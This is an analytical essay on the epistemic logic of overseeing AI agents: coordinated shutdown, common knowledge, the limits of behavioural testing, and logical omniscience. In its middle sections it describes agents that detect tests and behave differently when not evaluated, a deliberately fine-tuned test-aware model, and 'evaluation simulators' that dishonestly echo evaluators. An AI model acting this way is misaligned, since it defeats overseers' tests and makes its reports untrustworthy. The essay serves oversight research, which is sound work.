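Halpern and Moses also prove a more general theorem about such networks. Anything that becomes common knowledge when messages are delivered would also have become common knowledge if the network had delivered none. Two people who can see the same perfectly accurate clock still have common knowledge at six o'clock that it is six, so they could cut the agent off together at six every evening. But they cannot cut it off together in response to a fault that only h has seen.

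Moses explains why exact simultaneity needs common knowledge by applying his principle over and over:

- h revokes the credentials only if φ is true, and s cuts the network only when h revokes, so φ is true whenever s acts. By the principle, s must know it: K_s φ.
- h acts only when s does, so K_s φ is true whenever h acts. By the principle, h must know that: K_h K_s φ.
- s acts only when h does, so s must know that in turn: K_s K_h K_s φ.

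The argument never stops, and the infinite list of requirements it produces amounts to Cφ.

Varying delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when the network never loses messages. Suppose that h's message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and that it doesn't include the time it was sent. After one second, h knows that s has it. But s may have received it only at that moment and can't rule out that h had just sent it, so s has to wait another second to know that h knows. Halpern and Moses show that each further round of "h knows that s knows" takes one more second, so after an hour there are 3,600 rounds but still no common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one second, both would have common knowledge of it after one second.

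Since every real system has some uncertainty about timing, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge, even among people in one room. The manager who told h and s face to face that the behaviour was not bad would not have made this common knowledge either, because the two would not have taken in the words at exactly the same instant. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1999) calls this a paradox, because people need common knowledge to coordinate and seem to coordinate every day, and looks for the answer in how the modeller describes the situation. Halpern and Moses had already suggested that it is often safe to treat a group as having common knowledge if no member will ever come across evidence to the contrary. That is sensible for the meeting, but would not be for the shutdown if the upload starts within milliseconds.

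### Acting in order

Acting in sequence is much easier. Suppose the company removes the automatic upload, so that s may cut the network at any time after h revokes the credentials. Moses proves that s then needs the nested knowledge K_s K_h φ, meaning that s must know that h knows of the fault. If a third person, t, may archive the logs only after s has acted, t needs K_t K_s K_h φ. The proof assumes that φ stays true once it is true, and that all three remember having acted.

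One "revoked" message from h is enough for s, and if it goes missing, s does nothing and the order still holds. Moses cites a 1986 result by Chandy and Misra that, in networks with no limit on delivery times, this kind of nested knowledge can arise only through a chain of messages that passes through the people in the right order. Nested knowledge is necessary but may not be sufficient. If h learns of the fault and then hesitates, s could know that h knows before h has revoked anything, so s should wait for word of the revocation, not just of the fault.

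What people can infer from each other's actions also depends on whether they know each other's plans. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) uses the example of the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Player a gives a hint to player c, although b is next to play. If b knows a's strategy, b can infer from being passed over that she holds a playable card. But a can rely on this only if a knows that b knows the strategy. In the company, if h phones s only after the agent has read private data, and s knows this habit, s can infer from the ringing phone alone that the agent has read the data.

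Sierra Miranda and Studer also study an agreement problem in which one party silently picks one of two values by a fixed rule. The choice becomes common knowledge only if the rule already is. This is one stylised case, but it suggests that two overseers who each read the emergency plan in private are worse placed to act together than two who went through it together.

### Letting one person stop the agent

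Most of these difficulties disappear if one person may stop the agent alone. The shutdown in the example needed two people at once only because of the automatic upload and the standby copy. If an engineer removed both, either overseer could act first, and that overseer's own knowledge (K_h or K_s) would be enough.

How much that one person has to know depends on the rule for stopping. Under the rule "stop the agent only if its behaviour is bad", the knowledge of preconditions principle requires h to know that the behaviour is bad (K_h bad). In the four-world example neither overseer ever knows this, so neither could press the button without breaking the rule in some run. The company could instead allow h to stop the agent whenever h cannot rule out that the behaviour is bad. By negative introspection, h always knows whether this condition holds. With the access log, h could then stop the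 agent after every breach, but there would also be a false alarm at world 10. Unless false alarms do serious harm, it makes sense to require knowledge for an approval and only reasonable doubt for a stop.

A person who is allowed to stop the agent on their own still needs timely information and a switch that works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists accessible, observable and timely cues among the preconditions for monitoring, and a single overseer has no colleague to make up for a late cue. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work on AI agents, which may act faster than people can follow, interact with other agents and do things nobody can undo.

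An agent may also pass work to sub-agents run by other organisations, where h's button has no effect. For such cases, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. One person could then give the order, but the machines carrying it out would still have to coordinate. Halpern and Moses describe the same difficulty in databases spread over several sites. The sites record a transaction at slightly different times, and their records disagree during this "window of vulnerability", which designers accept but try to keep short.

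### Weaker forms of common knowledge

A group has common knowledge of φ when everyone knows both that φ is true and that the group has common knowledge of it. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms by relaxing "everyone knows", for example to "everyone knows at some moment within the same two seconds". Later work added others, and the table lists what each form lets people do.

| Form | What it permits | What it needs |
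|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound | All act within, say, two seconds of one another | Certain delivery, with delays that vary by at most two seconds |
| Eventual | If one acts, all the others do so sooner or later | Certain delivery, however slow |
| Timestamped | All act at an agreed time on their own clocks | Certain delivery before that time |
| Relative to events | Each acts at their own event, such as sending or receiving a message | Two events such that if one happens in a run, so does the other |
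| Probabilistic | Joint action that usually succeeds | Known chances of failure |

If the upload takes ten seconds to start, a two-second bound is good enough for h and s. Eventual common knowledge would suit a slower task, such as getting every branch office to block the agent's account. Neither form helps if the network may lose every message. Halpern and Moses prove that, under the same conditions as before, nobody acts even in a procedure that guarantees only that if one party acts, the other eventually will.

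For the timestamped form, h could write "fault confirmed; act at 14:05 by your own clock". If their clocks always agree exactly, h and s have full common knowledge at 14:05. If the clocks differ by at most a second, h and s act within a second of each other.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) argue that the standard definition is wrong to require that everyone gain common knowledge at the same time. On their definition, a fact can be common knowledge between h when h sends a message and s when s receives it, even if the message takes hours, provided that it is certain to arrive. In their example, two generals want to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be favourable and sends a messenger, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though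 both can recognise sundown. Common knowledge in the standard sense does not arise before sundown, which is too late to prepare. On the new definition, it arises early enough for one general to start preparing safely on sending the message and the other on receiving it. The same approach would work for a planned shutdown that needs long preparation. Their earlier paper, *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013), covers tasks that limit the time between one person's action and another's, such as "cut the network three to five seconds after the credentials are revoked".

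*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) replaces knowledge with degrees of belief for cases where failure is unlikely but possible. In its example, Alice and Bob should fire together, and Bob must fire in at least 95 per cent of the cases where Alice does. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if at least one arrives, which has a probability of 99 per cent. He replies "yes" if he is firing and "no" if he is not, and Alice fires whatever she hears. The procedure meets the requirement even though, in 0.9 per cent of cases, Alice receives a "no" and fires certain that Bob will not.

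Their main theorem is that a person's average degree of belief in φ when they act equals the probability that φ is true when they act. Alice is certain of success in 89.1 per cent of cases, 99 per cent confident in the 10 per cent where Bob's reply gets lost, and certain of failure in the rest, so her average confidence is 99 per cent. The theorem requires, roughly, that given what the person can see, the decision to act does not depend on whether φ is true.

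It applies to a single approver too. For 99 per cent of approved actions to be safe, the approver's confidence must average 99 per cent, and Zamir and Moses show that it must be at least 90 per cent in at least 90 per cent of approvals. Confidence here means the probability that an action is safe given the available information, not how sure the person feels. Calculating it requires a probability for every possible run, which few companies could supply for an AI agent.

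### When one party acts and the other sees

*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies a case without messages. A person has an alarm clock with two buttons. "Reset" turns the alarm off, and "toggle" turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The clock has no display, and the person may have pressed a button while asleep, so in the morning they do not know whether the alarm is on. An AI assistant can see whether the alarm is on but not which button the person presses, and it cannot press either button.

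One press of "reset" is enough for both to know that the alarm is off. Suppose it was off all along. The person cannot rule out that it was on. If it had been on, the AI would have seen it go off without being able to tell "reset" from "toggle". And a person who had pressed "toggle" would not know that the alarm was off. So the person does not know that the AI knows that the person knows it is off. Farestam and Gurov prove that every further reset adds two levels of "everyone knows", and that common knowledge never arises, however often the person presses. (Their exact count, 2n levels after n resets, is right if the alarm was off in the morning. If it was on, there is one level fewer.)

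The game partly resembles an emergency stop button with no status light. The overseer can press the button but cannot see its effect, while the agent, or a colleague at a dashboard, sees the effect but not what the overseer did. Oversight differs from the game in most other ways, since overseers normally see some of what the agent does, the agent also acts, and people can talk to one another. The result for the game also depends on both gaps in information. If the person could see a status light, or the AI could see a record of button presses, a single reset would make it common knowledge that the alarm is off. An overseer who just wants the agent to stop needs only K_h off, which the first press already provides.

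## Proofs about what an overseer's information can settle

The person with the alarm clock knows what each button does and is unsure only about the clock's current state. People who oversee an AI agent are usually also unsure what the agent would do in new situations, even if they have a complete log of its past messages. Several proofs published in 2026 show that an overseer's observations sometimes cannot settle such questions. Most describe two situations that look the same to the overseer but call for different answers.

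### Uncertainty about the input and uncertainty about the function

Logicians model a simple decision system, or classifier, as a function that assigns an output to every input. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) starts by assuming that this function is fully known. In its example, a system accepts a loan application only if the applicant has a job and is either male or a property owner. Alice has a job but owns no property, so the system rejects her. Anyone who knows the function can work out that it would have accepted a man in her position. An extension of the logic adds uncertainty about the actual input, such as whether the applicant owns property.

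With a system trained by machine learning, people are often unsure of the function itself. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, therefore define a possible world as a pair, made up of an input and a candidate function. Their logic has two operators:

- □_I φ: with the actual function, φ is true on every input.
- □_F φ: on the actual input, φ is true under every candidate function.

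Both operators obey the S5 principles, and □_F serves as K_h for an overseer who can see the input but does not know the function. If "safe" means that the agent's output is acceptable, □_I safe means that the agent is safe on every input, whether or not anyone knows it. The overseer h knows this only if □_F □_I safe is true.

Liu and Lorini's example is a program that accepts or rejects conference papers based on four yes/no features: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. There are 16 possible inputs and so 65,536 possible functions. An author knows only that the program accepts papers with all four features, that gaining a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and that the program rejects every paper that is not anonymous. These three facts leave 19 candidates. The author knows that a paper with her name on it will be rejected, because all 19 functions reject it.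 She can't tell whether the program will accept an anonymous paper that is original but neither significant nor clear, because some of the 19 accept it and others reject it.

When she learns something about the program, she discards the functions that conflict with what she learned. The set of inputs stays the same, because learning how a program behaves does not rule out any paper as an input.

### Testing eight inputs

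Suppose the company describes each request to its correspondence agent by three yes/no features: whether it involves private data, whether the recipient is outside the company, and whether it is marked urgent. This gives eight inputs. The agent's handling of each one is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate functions.

Overseer h tests the four non-urgent requests, plus the urgent request with no private data and no outside recipient, and the agent passes all five tests. Each pass halves the number of candidate functions, which leaves eight, one for each combination of behaviors on the three untested inputs. One of the eight is safe on every input, and the other seven are unsafe on at least one. So h does not know that the agent is safe on every input, even if it is. Two candidates remain even after seven passes, so h needs the eighth test to know whether the agent is safe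 on every input. A single failure on any test is enough for h to know that the agent is not safe on every input.

Other information can replace tests. Suppose h knows that adding private data, an outside recipient or urgency to a request never turns unsafe handling into safe handling. Then one pass on the request with all three features is enough, because a failure on any other request would imply a failure on this one. But h would need to learn this general fact from something other than a few passed tests.

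Thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion possible inputs, and an agent that reads free text has far more. Agents built on language models also choose their words partly at random, so testing an input once may not tell h what the agent will do with that input next time. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, counts the random seed as part of the input. This makes the agent a function again, but with many more inputs to test.

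### Agents that respond to signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar result about tests of whether a language model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend in all circumstances. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts.
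- There are two possible agents that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's responses. The two agents respond alike throughout the test, so both are equally likely to produce any given record, and no analysis of the record can show which agent produced it. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability".

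The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The eight functions left after h's five tests already satisfy that assumption, and none of them involves recognising a test. But the signal matters because it makes even exhaustive testing insufficient. Suppose each request has a fourth feature, whether it is part of a test, which the agent can detect and h cannot hide. There are then 16 inputs and 65,536 functions, and h can test only half of the inputs. After the agent passes all eight possible tests, 256 candidates remain, and 255 of them misbehave on some real request.

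Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another follows the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three pass the tests, so the theorem covers ordinary brittleness as well as agents that pursue a different goal when nobody is testing them.

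Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt made clear that it was an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. Such agents can therefore exist, but one deliberately built example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. The theorem is explicitly conditional, so the tests may be enough if h knows something about the training that rules out one of the two agents.

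Another result limits how much the probability of any given behaviour can differ between testing and real use. The difference is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the agent's inputs reveal about which of the two it is in. I is zero if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if the agent can always tell. The bound guarantees a difference below one percentage point only if I is below 0.00005, so a tester who wants that guarantee needs tests that are almost perfect copies of real use.

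### Answers that cost too much to check

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, consider a supervisor who sees only the text of a model's answers. Someone asks the model what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to report the conclusion in a world where the study exists, and to decline to answer in a world where it does not.

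The first theorem is about a model whose response depends only on the question. To be 90 per cent reliable in both worlds, the model would have to give the correct answer with a probability of at least 0.9 in one and decline with a probability of at least 0.9 in the other. This is impossible, because its response probabilities are the same in both worlds and these two cannot add up to more than 1. The argument is valid, but it probably applies to fewer questions than it seems to. If the study existed, the training text might well mention it, so the two worlds would tend to produce different models. The theorem matters most for facts that left no trace in training, such as what happened this morning.

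The other main theorem allows the model to look up documents and limits the supervisor instead. The supervisor has a fixed budget for checking each answer, and checking a certain plausible answer would exceed this budget in both worlds. The supervisor therefore sees the same question and the same unchecked answer in both, and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning method based on these rewards can teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other.

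This conclusion seems too strong. The model may find different documents in the two worlds, and it could learn from questions that are easy to check to decline whenever a search finds nothing. The proof shows only that the model cannot learn the difference from rewards for this particular answer. Mason and Anand also say their result concerns the supervision of deployed systems, where checks have to be quick, although the theorem is about learning.

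Regardless of this, if the answer reads the same in both worlds and the overseer h does not have time to check it, h does not know whether the study exists. That time limit is realistic for someone who has a minute per message, but less so where a database lookup would be enough. Long answers are harder to check because h also has to check that their claims are consistent with one another, and ten claims form 45 pairs.

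Mason and Anand show that extra reviewers do not help if each one reads only the previous reviewer's verdict. If the first reviewer had the same information in both worlds, the next reviewer cannot learn from the verdict which world is actual. A reviewer who searches a library catalogue for the study is not limited in this way.

### Training an agent to report what it believes

Another approach is to ask the agent, which may know more than the overseer. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows. Something is latent if the people asking cannot observe it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which variables affect which others and what the agent can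 see when it decides. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be true.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct. During training, a human engineer acts as the evaluator and rewards each answer that matches the engineer's own best guess. The engineer makes learnable mistakes if, for some training question, the agent's information indicates that the true answer differs from the one the engineer will give. For instance, if the engineer approves any code with tidy comments, the agent earns the reward by calling faulty code correct when its comments are tidy. Friedl and colleagues prove that if there are learnable mistakes, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest in this way. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The proof relies on the reward depending only on agreement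 with the evaluator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same rewards. If the training method does not favor one equally successful agent over another, it may produce either one, and the answers given in training do not show which. The two agents would answer differently about code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where an honest answer would be most useful.

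The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training methods probably favour some agents over others, perhaps those that are easier to learn, but the proof does not establish which agent is easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues also assume that agents perform optimally, which real agents only approximate, and that developers and agents describe the world with the same variables. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. This assumption is more realistic for an agent that only answers questions than for one that sends messages.

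### Reading the agent's internal activations

In these proofs, the overseer has only the agent's behaviour, its text or feedback on its answers. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, including its activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. A reading of the activations becomes part of h's local state, but it helps only if it differs between two worlds that h previously could not tell apart.

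After the five tests described above, h still has eight candidate functions. Suppose a reading shows that the agent's output never depends on whether a request is urgent. The three untested requests are all urgent, and the agent has already passed the test on the non-urgent version of each. Together, the reading and the tests rule out all seven unsafe functions, so h knows that the agent is safe on every input. If the reading shows only that the agent registers urgency somewhere, all eight candidates remain, because an agent can register a feature without acting on it.

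Similarly, a reading that reveals the topic of a question cannot separate an honest agent from an evaluation simulator, but one that reveals whether the agent is predicting the evaluator's opinion might. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback in training, which their theorem about behaviour does not rule out. Santos-Grueiro cautions that showing that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule of thumb remains an open problem.

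Mason and Anand propose that providers publish the model's uncertainty about each word alongside its text. They argue that ordinary training cannot adjust this signal without also affecting whether the answers are correct, but they leave open whether someone could do so deliberately. Experiments are needed to determine how well such signals work in practice.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the reading. Friedl and colleagues describe an operator who receives the same laser-scan data as a drone but cannot interpret it, so the drone may have a much better idea than the operator of the objects around it. Overseers face the same problem on a far larger scale with an agent's weights, the numbers fixed by its training.

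### Adding monitors and probes

Mahran groups inputs that an observer cannot tell apart into cells, as economists do with worlds. Mahran's one axiom is that an observer's response depends only on which cell the input is in, so the observer must give the same verdict on every input in a cell.

So another monitor adds information only if it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. In the four-world example, h and s can tell all the worlds apart between them, so a third employee with a copy of either log adds nothing to their distributed knowledge. The third employee might notice an entry that h overlooked, but that makes up for inattention and does not add information. Running the same AI judge several times adds no distinctions either. The new distinction also has to be relevant. A monitor that records the language of each message separates many pairs of messages, but may not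 help anyone tell whether private data has left the company.

Mahran applies the same reasoning to probes, which read a model's activations and return a summary. If a probe returns different values for two inputs, the activations must differ, but they may also differ when it returns the same value. Suppose an agent's activations are (3, 1) for a test prompt and (1, 3) for a real request, and the probe adds the two numbers. It returns 4 both times, so someone relying on it might wrongly conclude that the agent cannot tell tests from real use. A probe can show that a distinction is absent from the activations it reads only if it never returns the same value for different activations.

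Mahran's account treats two inputs as either separate or merged, but real networks can store features that overlap and partly interfere. Even when the activations distinguish two inputs, the agent may not use that distinction.

### High confidence instead of knowledge

Friedl and colleagues call a fact knowable if one answer has a probability of 1 whatever the observer might see. For most purposes, overseers might need a probability of only 99 or 99.99 per cent, which they can reach without testing every input.

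High confidence about each of many messages, unlike knowledge, does not always carry over to all of them together. If h knows that each of a hundred messages is safe, h knows that all of them are. But if h is 99 per cent confident about each, and the risks are independent, the probability that all hundred are safe is only about 37 per cent. An overseer who takes automation bias seriously can reason this way. A requirement for high confidence must therefore specify whether it applies to each action or to a month of actions taken together.

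A clean test record gives a statistical upper bound on how often a model produces harmful output. *AdvBench*, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful output on any of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful outputs on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 per cent, since a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. An agent that handles 1,000 messages a day could still commit five or six breaches daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

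Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a record should change someone's mind. Suppose h thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent. After 520 clean tests, h should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44 per cent. Clean records are much better evidence about common harms. If the two possible rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, even a record with one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually produce more failures. But h still knows from that one failure that the agent is not safe on every input.

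These calculations assume that the tests are roughly independent and resemble real use. An agent that recognises tests may violate the second assumption, and running more tests of the same kind does not fix this. Santos-Grueiro's bound partly addresses the problem. If the tests are realistic enough to keep the difference in behaviour between testing and real use below one percentage point, the 0.57 per cent limit becomes about 1.6 per cent in real use. But applying the bound requires first measuring how much the agent can infer about its situation.

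Testers also may not know what kinds of failure to expect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next input causes a failure not seen before. Without assumptions about the inputs, testers cannot set a bound below 100 per cent in advance, because the failures might be spread over a huge number of rare types. The method recalculates the bound as results come in, and testers stop when it is low enough. This controls the risk of stopping too early if testers draw the inputs independently from a single distribution.

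Some statistical methods are also very cautious. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, but concedes that the formula may greatly overstate the failure rate. With 520 clean tests, it gives an upper limit of 5.4 per cent, about nine times the exact limit. Developers might therefore have to retrain or abandon a system that is safe enough. Even with this caution, the true rate could be above the certified one, and regulators would have to accept that risk explicitly.

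For tasks with several steps, conclusions from testing also depend on what is assumed to happen after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent just before each step, ten times per step, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The test results support this for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

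Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. It is not enough for this to hold on average. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step in 1 per cent of its campaigns and fails at every step in the rest. Tests of separate steps would show a 1 per cent success rate, and multiplying the rates for two steps would suggest that the agent completes a two-step task once in 10,000 campaigns, when it actually does so once in 100. The tests do not check the transport assumption, so confidence in it has to come from somewhere else.

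## Why knowing the weights is not knowing the behaviour

The overseers considered so far have lacked information. Suppose instead that overseer h works for the agent's developer and has all of the agent's weights, along with the decoding rule that turns the network's numbers into words, including the random seed if the agent picks its words partly by chance. Together, the weights and decoding rule determine the agent's output for every possible input. On the standard definition of knowledge, h therefore knows what the agent would do in any situation, including whether some request could make it leak private data. But most people who have a language model's weights on their computer plainly don't know this.

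### Omniscience follows from the definition

K_h φ requires only that φ is true at every world h cannot rule out, not that h has worked it out. This has some strong consequences:

- h's knowledge is closed under implication, so h knows everything that follows from what h knows.
- h knows every logically valid statement, however long, because a valid statement is true at every world.
- If two statements are true at exactly the same worlds, h knows both or neither.

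Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show the problem with treating logically equivalent statements alike. William III of England, who died in 1702, could know that England was able to avoid a war with France. That statement is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot". William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew this too.

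Hintikka saw the problem with closure in his 1962 book, where he wrote that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", especially if the two are complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first responded by keeping the logic and calling q "defensible" given what the person knows, and its denial "indefensible". Critics objected that this treats a limit in the person's reasoning as a fault in the statement.

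### The overseer who has the weights

The argument about h takes four steps:

1. The weights and the decoding rule are part of h's local state, so they are the same at every world h cannot rule out.
2. The agent therefore computes the same function from inputs to outputs at all of those worlds.
3. If this function gives output o for input i, then "given i, the agent outputs o" is true at all of those worlds, and h knows it. The same goes for every other input.
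4. By closure, h knows whether the agent is safe on every input.

The argument assumes that every world in the model obeys ordinary arithmetic and that the computer running the agent works correctly. Under these assumptions, h still does not know some things, such as which messages will arrive tomorrow, but does know what the agent would do with each message that could arrive.

Researchers who have had a model's weights for months still make discoveries about it, yet this account implies that interpretability research could teach h nothing about the agent. An overseer who has only test results can rule out candidate functions by reading the activations, but h has only one candidate left. Whatever researchers discover about how the network computes its outputs is true at every world h considers possible, so h already knew it.

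The overseer h lacks the computation to check every possible input. If the agent's input consists of 60 yes/no features, there are 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take roughly 36 years. Language models have far more possible inputs. A prompt of just 100 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. h can find out what the agent does with one particular message by running the agent on it, which takes little computation. Statements containing "every" or "never" take far more computation to check, and safety requirements are usually of that kind.

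### Awareness and impossible worlds

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 that a person explicitly knows φ only if φ is true at every world they cannot rule out and they are also aware of φ. They modelled awareness as a list of formulas for each world. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, this approach works well for modelling someone who has never thought of some basic possibility. For example, if nobody at the company has realised that the agent could leak data through the web addresses it looks up, then no formula about this kind of leak is on anyone's list, and nobody explicitly knows anything about it.

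Overseers do have such blind spots, but they don't explain why overseer h doesn't know whether the agent is safe, because h has thought of the question and understands every word of it. In the version of awareness that economists favour, a person who is aware of some basic facts is aware of every formula built from them. So h is aware of "the agent is safe on every input" and, if it is true, counts as knowing it. The logic in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* has the same result, because it requires a person to grasp a statement's topic, and the topic of a long statement is the combined topics of its parts. A modeller could remove the statement by hand from the list of statements h is aware of, but the list would then record what h has managed to work out without explaining why.

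Hintikka later repaired this by adding impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. In one such world, the agent has its actual weights and yet leaks data on an input for which those weights produce a harmless reply. Because h has not done the arithmetic, h cannot rule this world out, and so does not know that the agent is safe. This is the right result, but the modeller has to decide which impossible worlds h considers. If h considers all of them, h knows nothing, not even that each message is either safe or unsafe. To include only the worlds whose contradictions h would miss, the modeller must already know what h would notice.

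Halpern and Pucella prove that both approaches can reproduce any finite list of known statements, provided the model allows a person to consider no ordinary world possible. Either approach can therefore describe almost any overseer, but the modeller has to find out separately what a particular overseer knows.

They also show that the two approaches differ once probabilities are added. Suppose h has checked many inputs and wants to give "the agent is safe on every input" a probability of 90 per cent. With awareness, all the ordinary laws of probability still hold, and any fact that the weights settle gets a probability of 1 or 0. Impossible worlds allow 90 per cent, but they also allow h to give "the agent is not safe on every input" 90 per cent as well. The only rule left that concerns probabilities alone is that each must lie between 0 and 1.

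### Prices and justifications

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for probabilities of this kind, called logical induction. They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A procedure that updates these prices daily meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price stayed at 50 cents for a series of statements that all turned out to be true, a simple trader could keep buying at a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a procedure that meets the standard and proved that it learns many such patterns well before it could prove the individual statements.

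On this account, h can reasonably be 90 per cent confident that the agent is safe and revise that figure as calculations finish, without observing anything new about the agent. But the guarantees are about the long run, so they do not limit how wrong the figure for a particular agent may be on the day the company deploys it. The procedure is also much too slow for practical use.

Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov developed from the 1990s, tracks reasons. It replaces K_h φ with t:φ, "t is a justification for φ". If s justifies φ → ψ and t justifies φ, then s·t justifies ψ, so a conclusion that takes many steps has a long justification. For each input to the 60-feature agent, h can produce a short justification by running the agent. The obvious justification for "safe on every input" combines 1.15 × 10¹⁸ of these.

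If h counted as knowing φ whenever a justification for φ exists, h would again be omniscient, because s·t exists whenever s and t do. To avoid this, the modeller has to limit the length of the justifications h can find or check. Whether h knows that the agent is safe then depends on whether "the agent is safe" has a short enough justification.

### Knowledge as what a procedure can compute

Halpern and colleagues build the limit on computation into the local state. The state now consists of h's data and the algorithm h uses to answer questions about it. Given a formula φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that h does not know φ, which is different from φ being false. X_h φ, read "h has algorithmic knowledge of φ", is true if the algorithm returns "Yes".

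One of their examples closely resembles the overseer who has the weights. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has data that determines the original text, but recovering that text without the secret key would take an enormous amount of computing power. By the standard definition, the interceptor knows what the message says, but only the person with the key has algorithmic knowledge of it.

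This definition seems to suit oversight better than the others. Under it, "h knows that the message is safe" means that h's checking procedure returns "Yes" before the message goes out. Suppose h's procedure for the 60-feature agent runs the agent on a billion random inputs a second, never repeating one, and stops after a day. When the query is whether h knows that the agent is safe on every input, the procedure returns "No" if it finds an unsafe output, "Yes" if it gets through all the inputs, and "?" if it runs out of time.

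In a day the procedure covers about 86 trillion inputs, or 0.0075 per cent of the total. If the agent is safe on all of them, h gets "?". If exactly one input is unsafe, the procedure has a 0.0075 per cent chance of finding it. A procedure that runs the agent on one given message can return "Yes" or "No" almost at once. So far the definition gives the results we would want.

However, the definition leaves much for the modeller to add, including a time limit. Halpern and colleagues treat every algorithm as finishing within one round, the model's basic unit of time, and let the modeller decide how long a round lasts. If messages go out one minute after the agent writes them, the model needs rounds of a minute or less, with any longer calculation spread over several rounds.

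Algorithmic knowledge is also only a kind of belief, because an algorithm can return "Yes" when φ is false. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when K_h φ is true and "No" only when K_h φ is false. An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound but not much use, so they also define completeness for a chosen set of questions and situations. For example, a tool for approving messages has to give a definite answer to "Is this safe to send?" when a message is waiting, but it can return "?" to everything else. The tool's designer still needs the standard definition, because showing that the tool is sound requires reasoning about K_h.

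h's knowledge also depends on which algorithm h actually uses. For any yes/no question about the weights, either a trivial program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right answer, but having both programs does not amount to knowing the answer. The local state therefore has to contain the algorithm that h uses at that moment.

This approach avoids omniscience, but without further assumptions about the algorithm, nothing follows from X_h φ. For example, the algorithm could return "Yes" for "messages 1 and 2 are both safe" and "?" for "message 1 is safe", so an auditor has to examine it for each kind of question.

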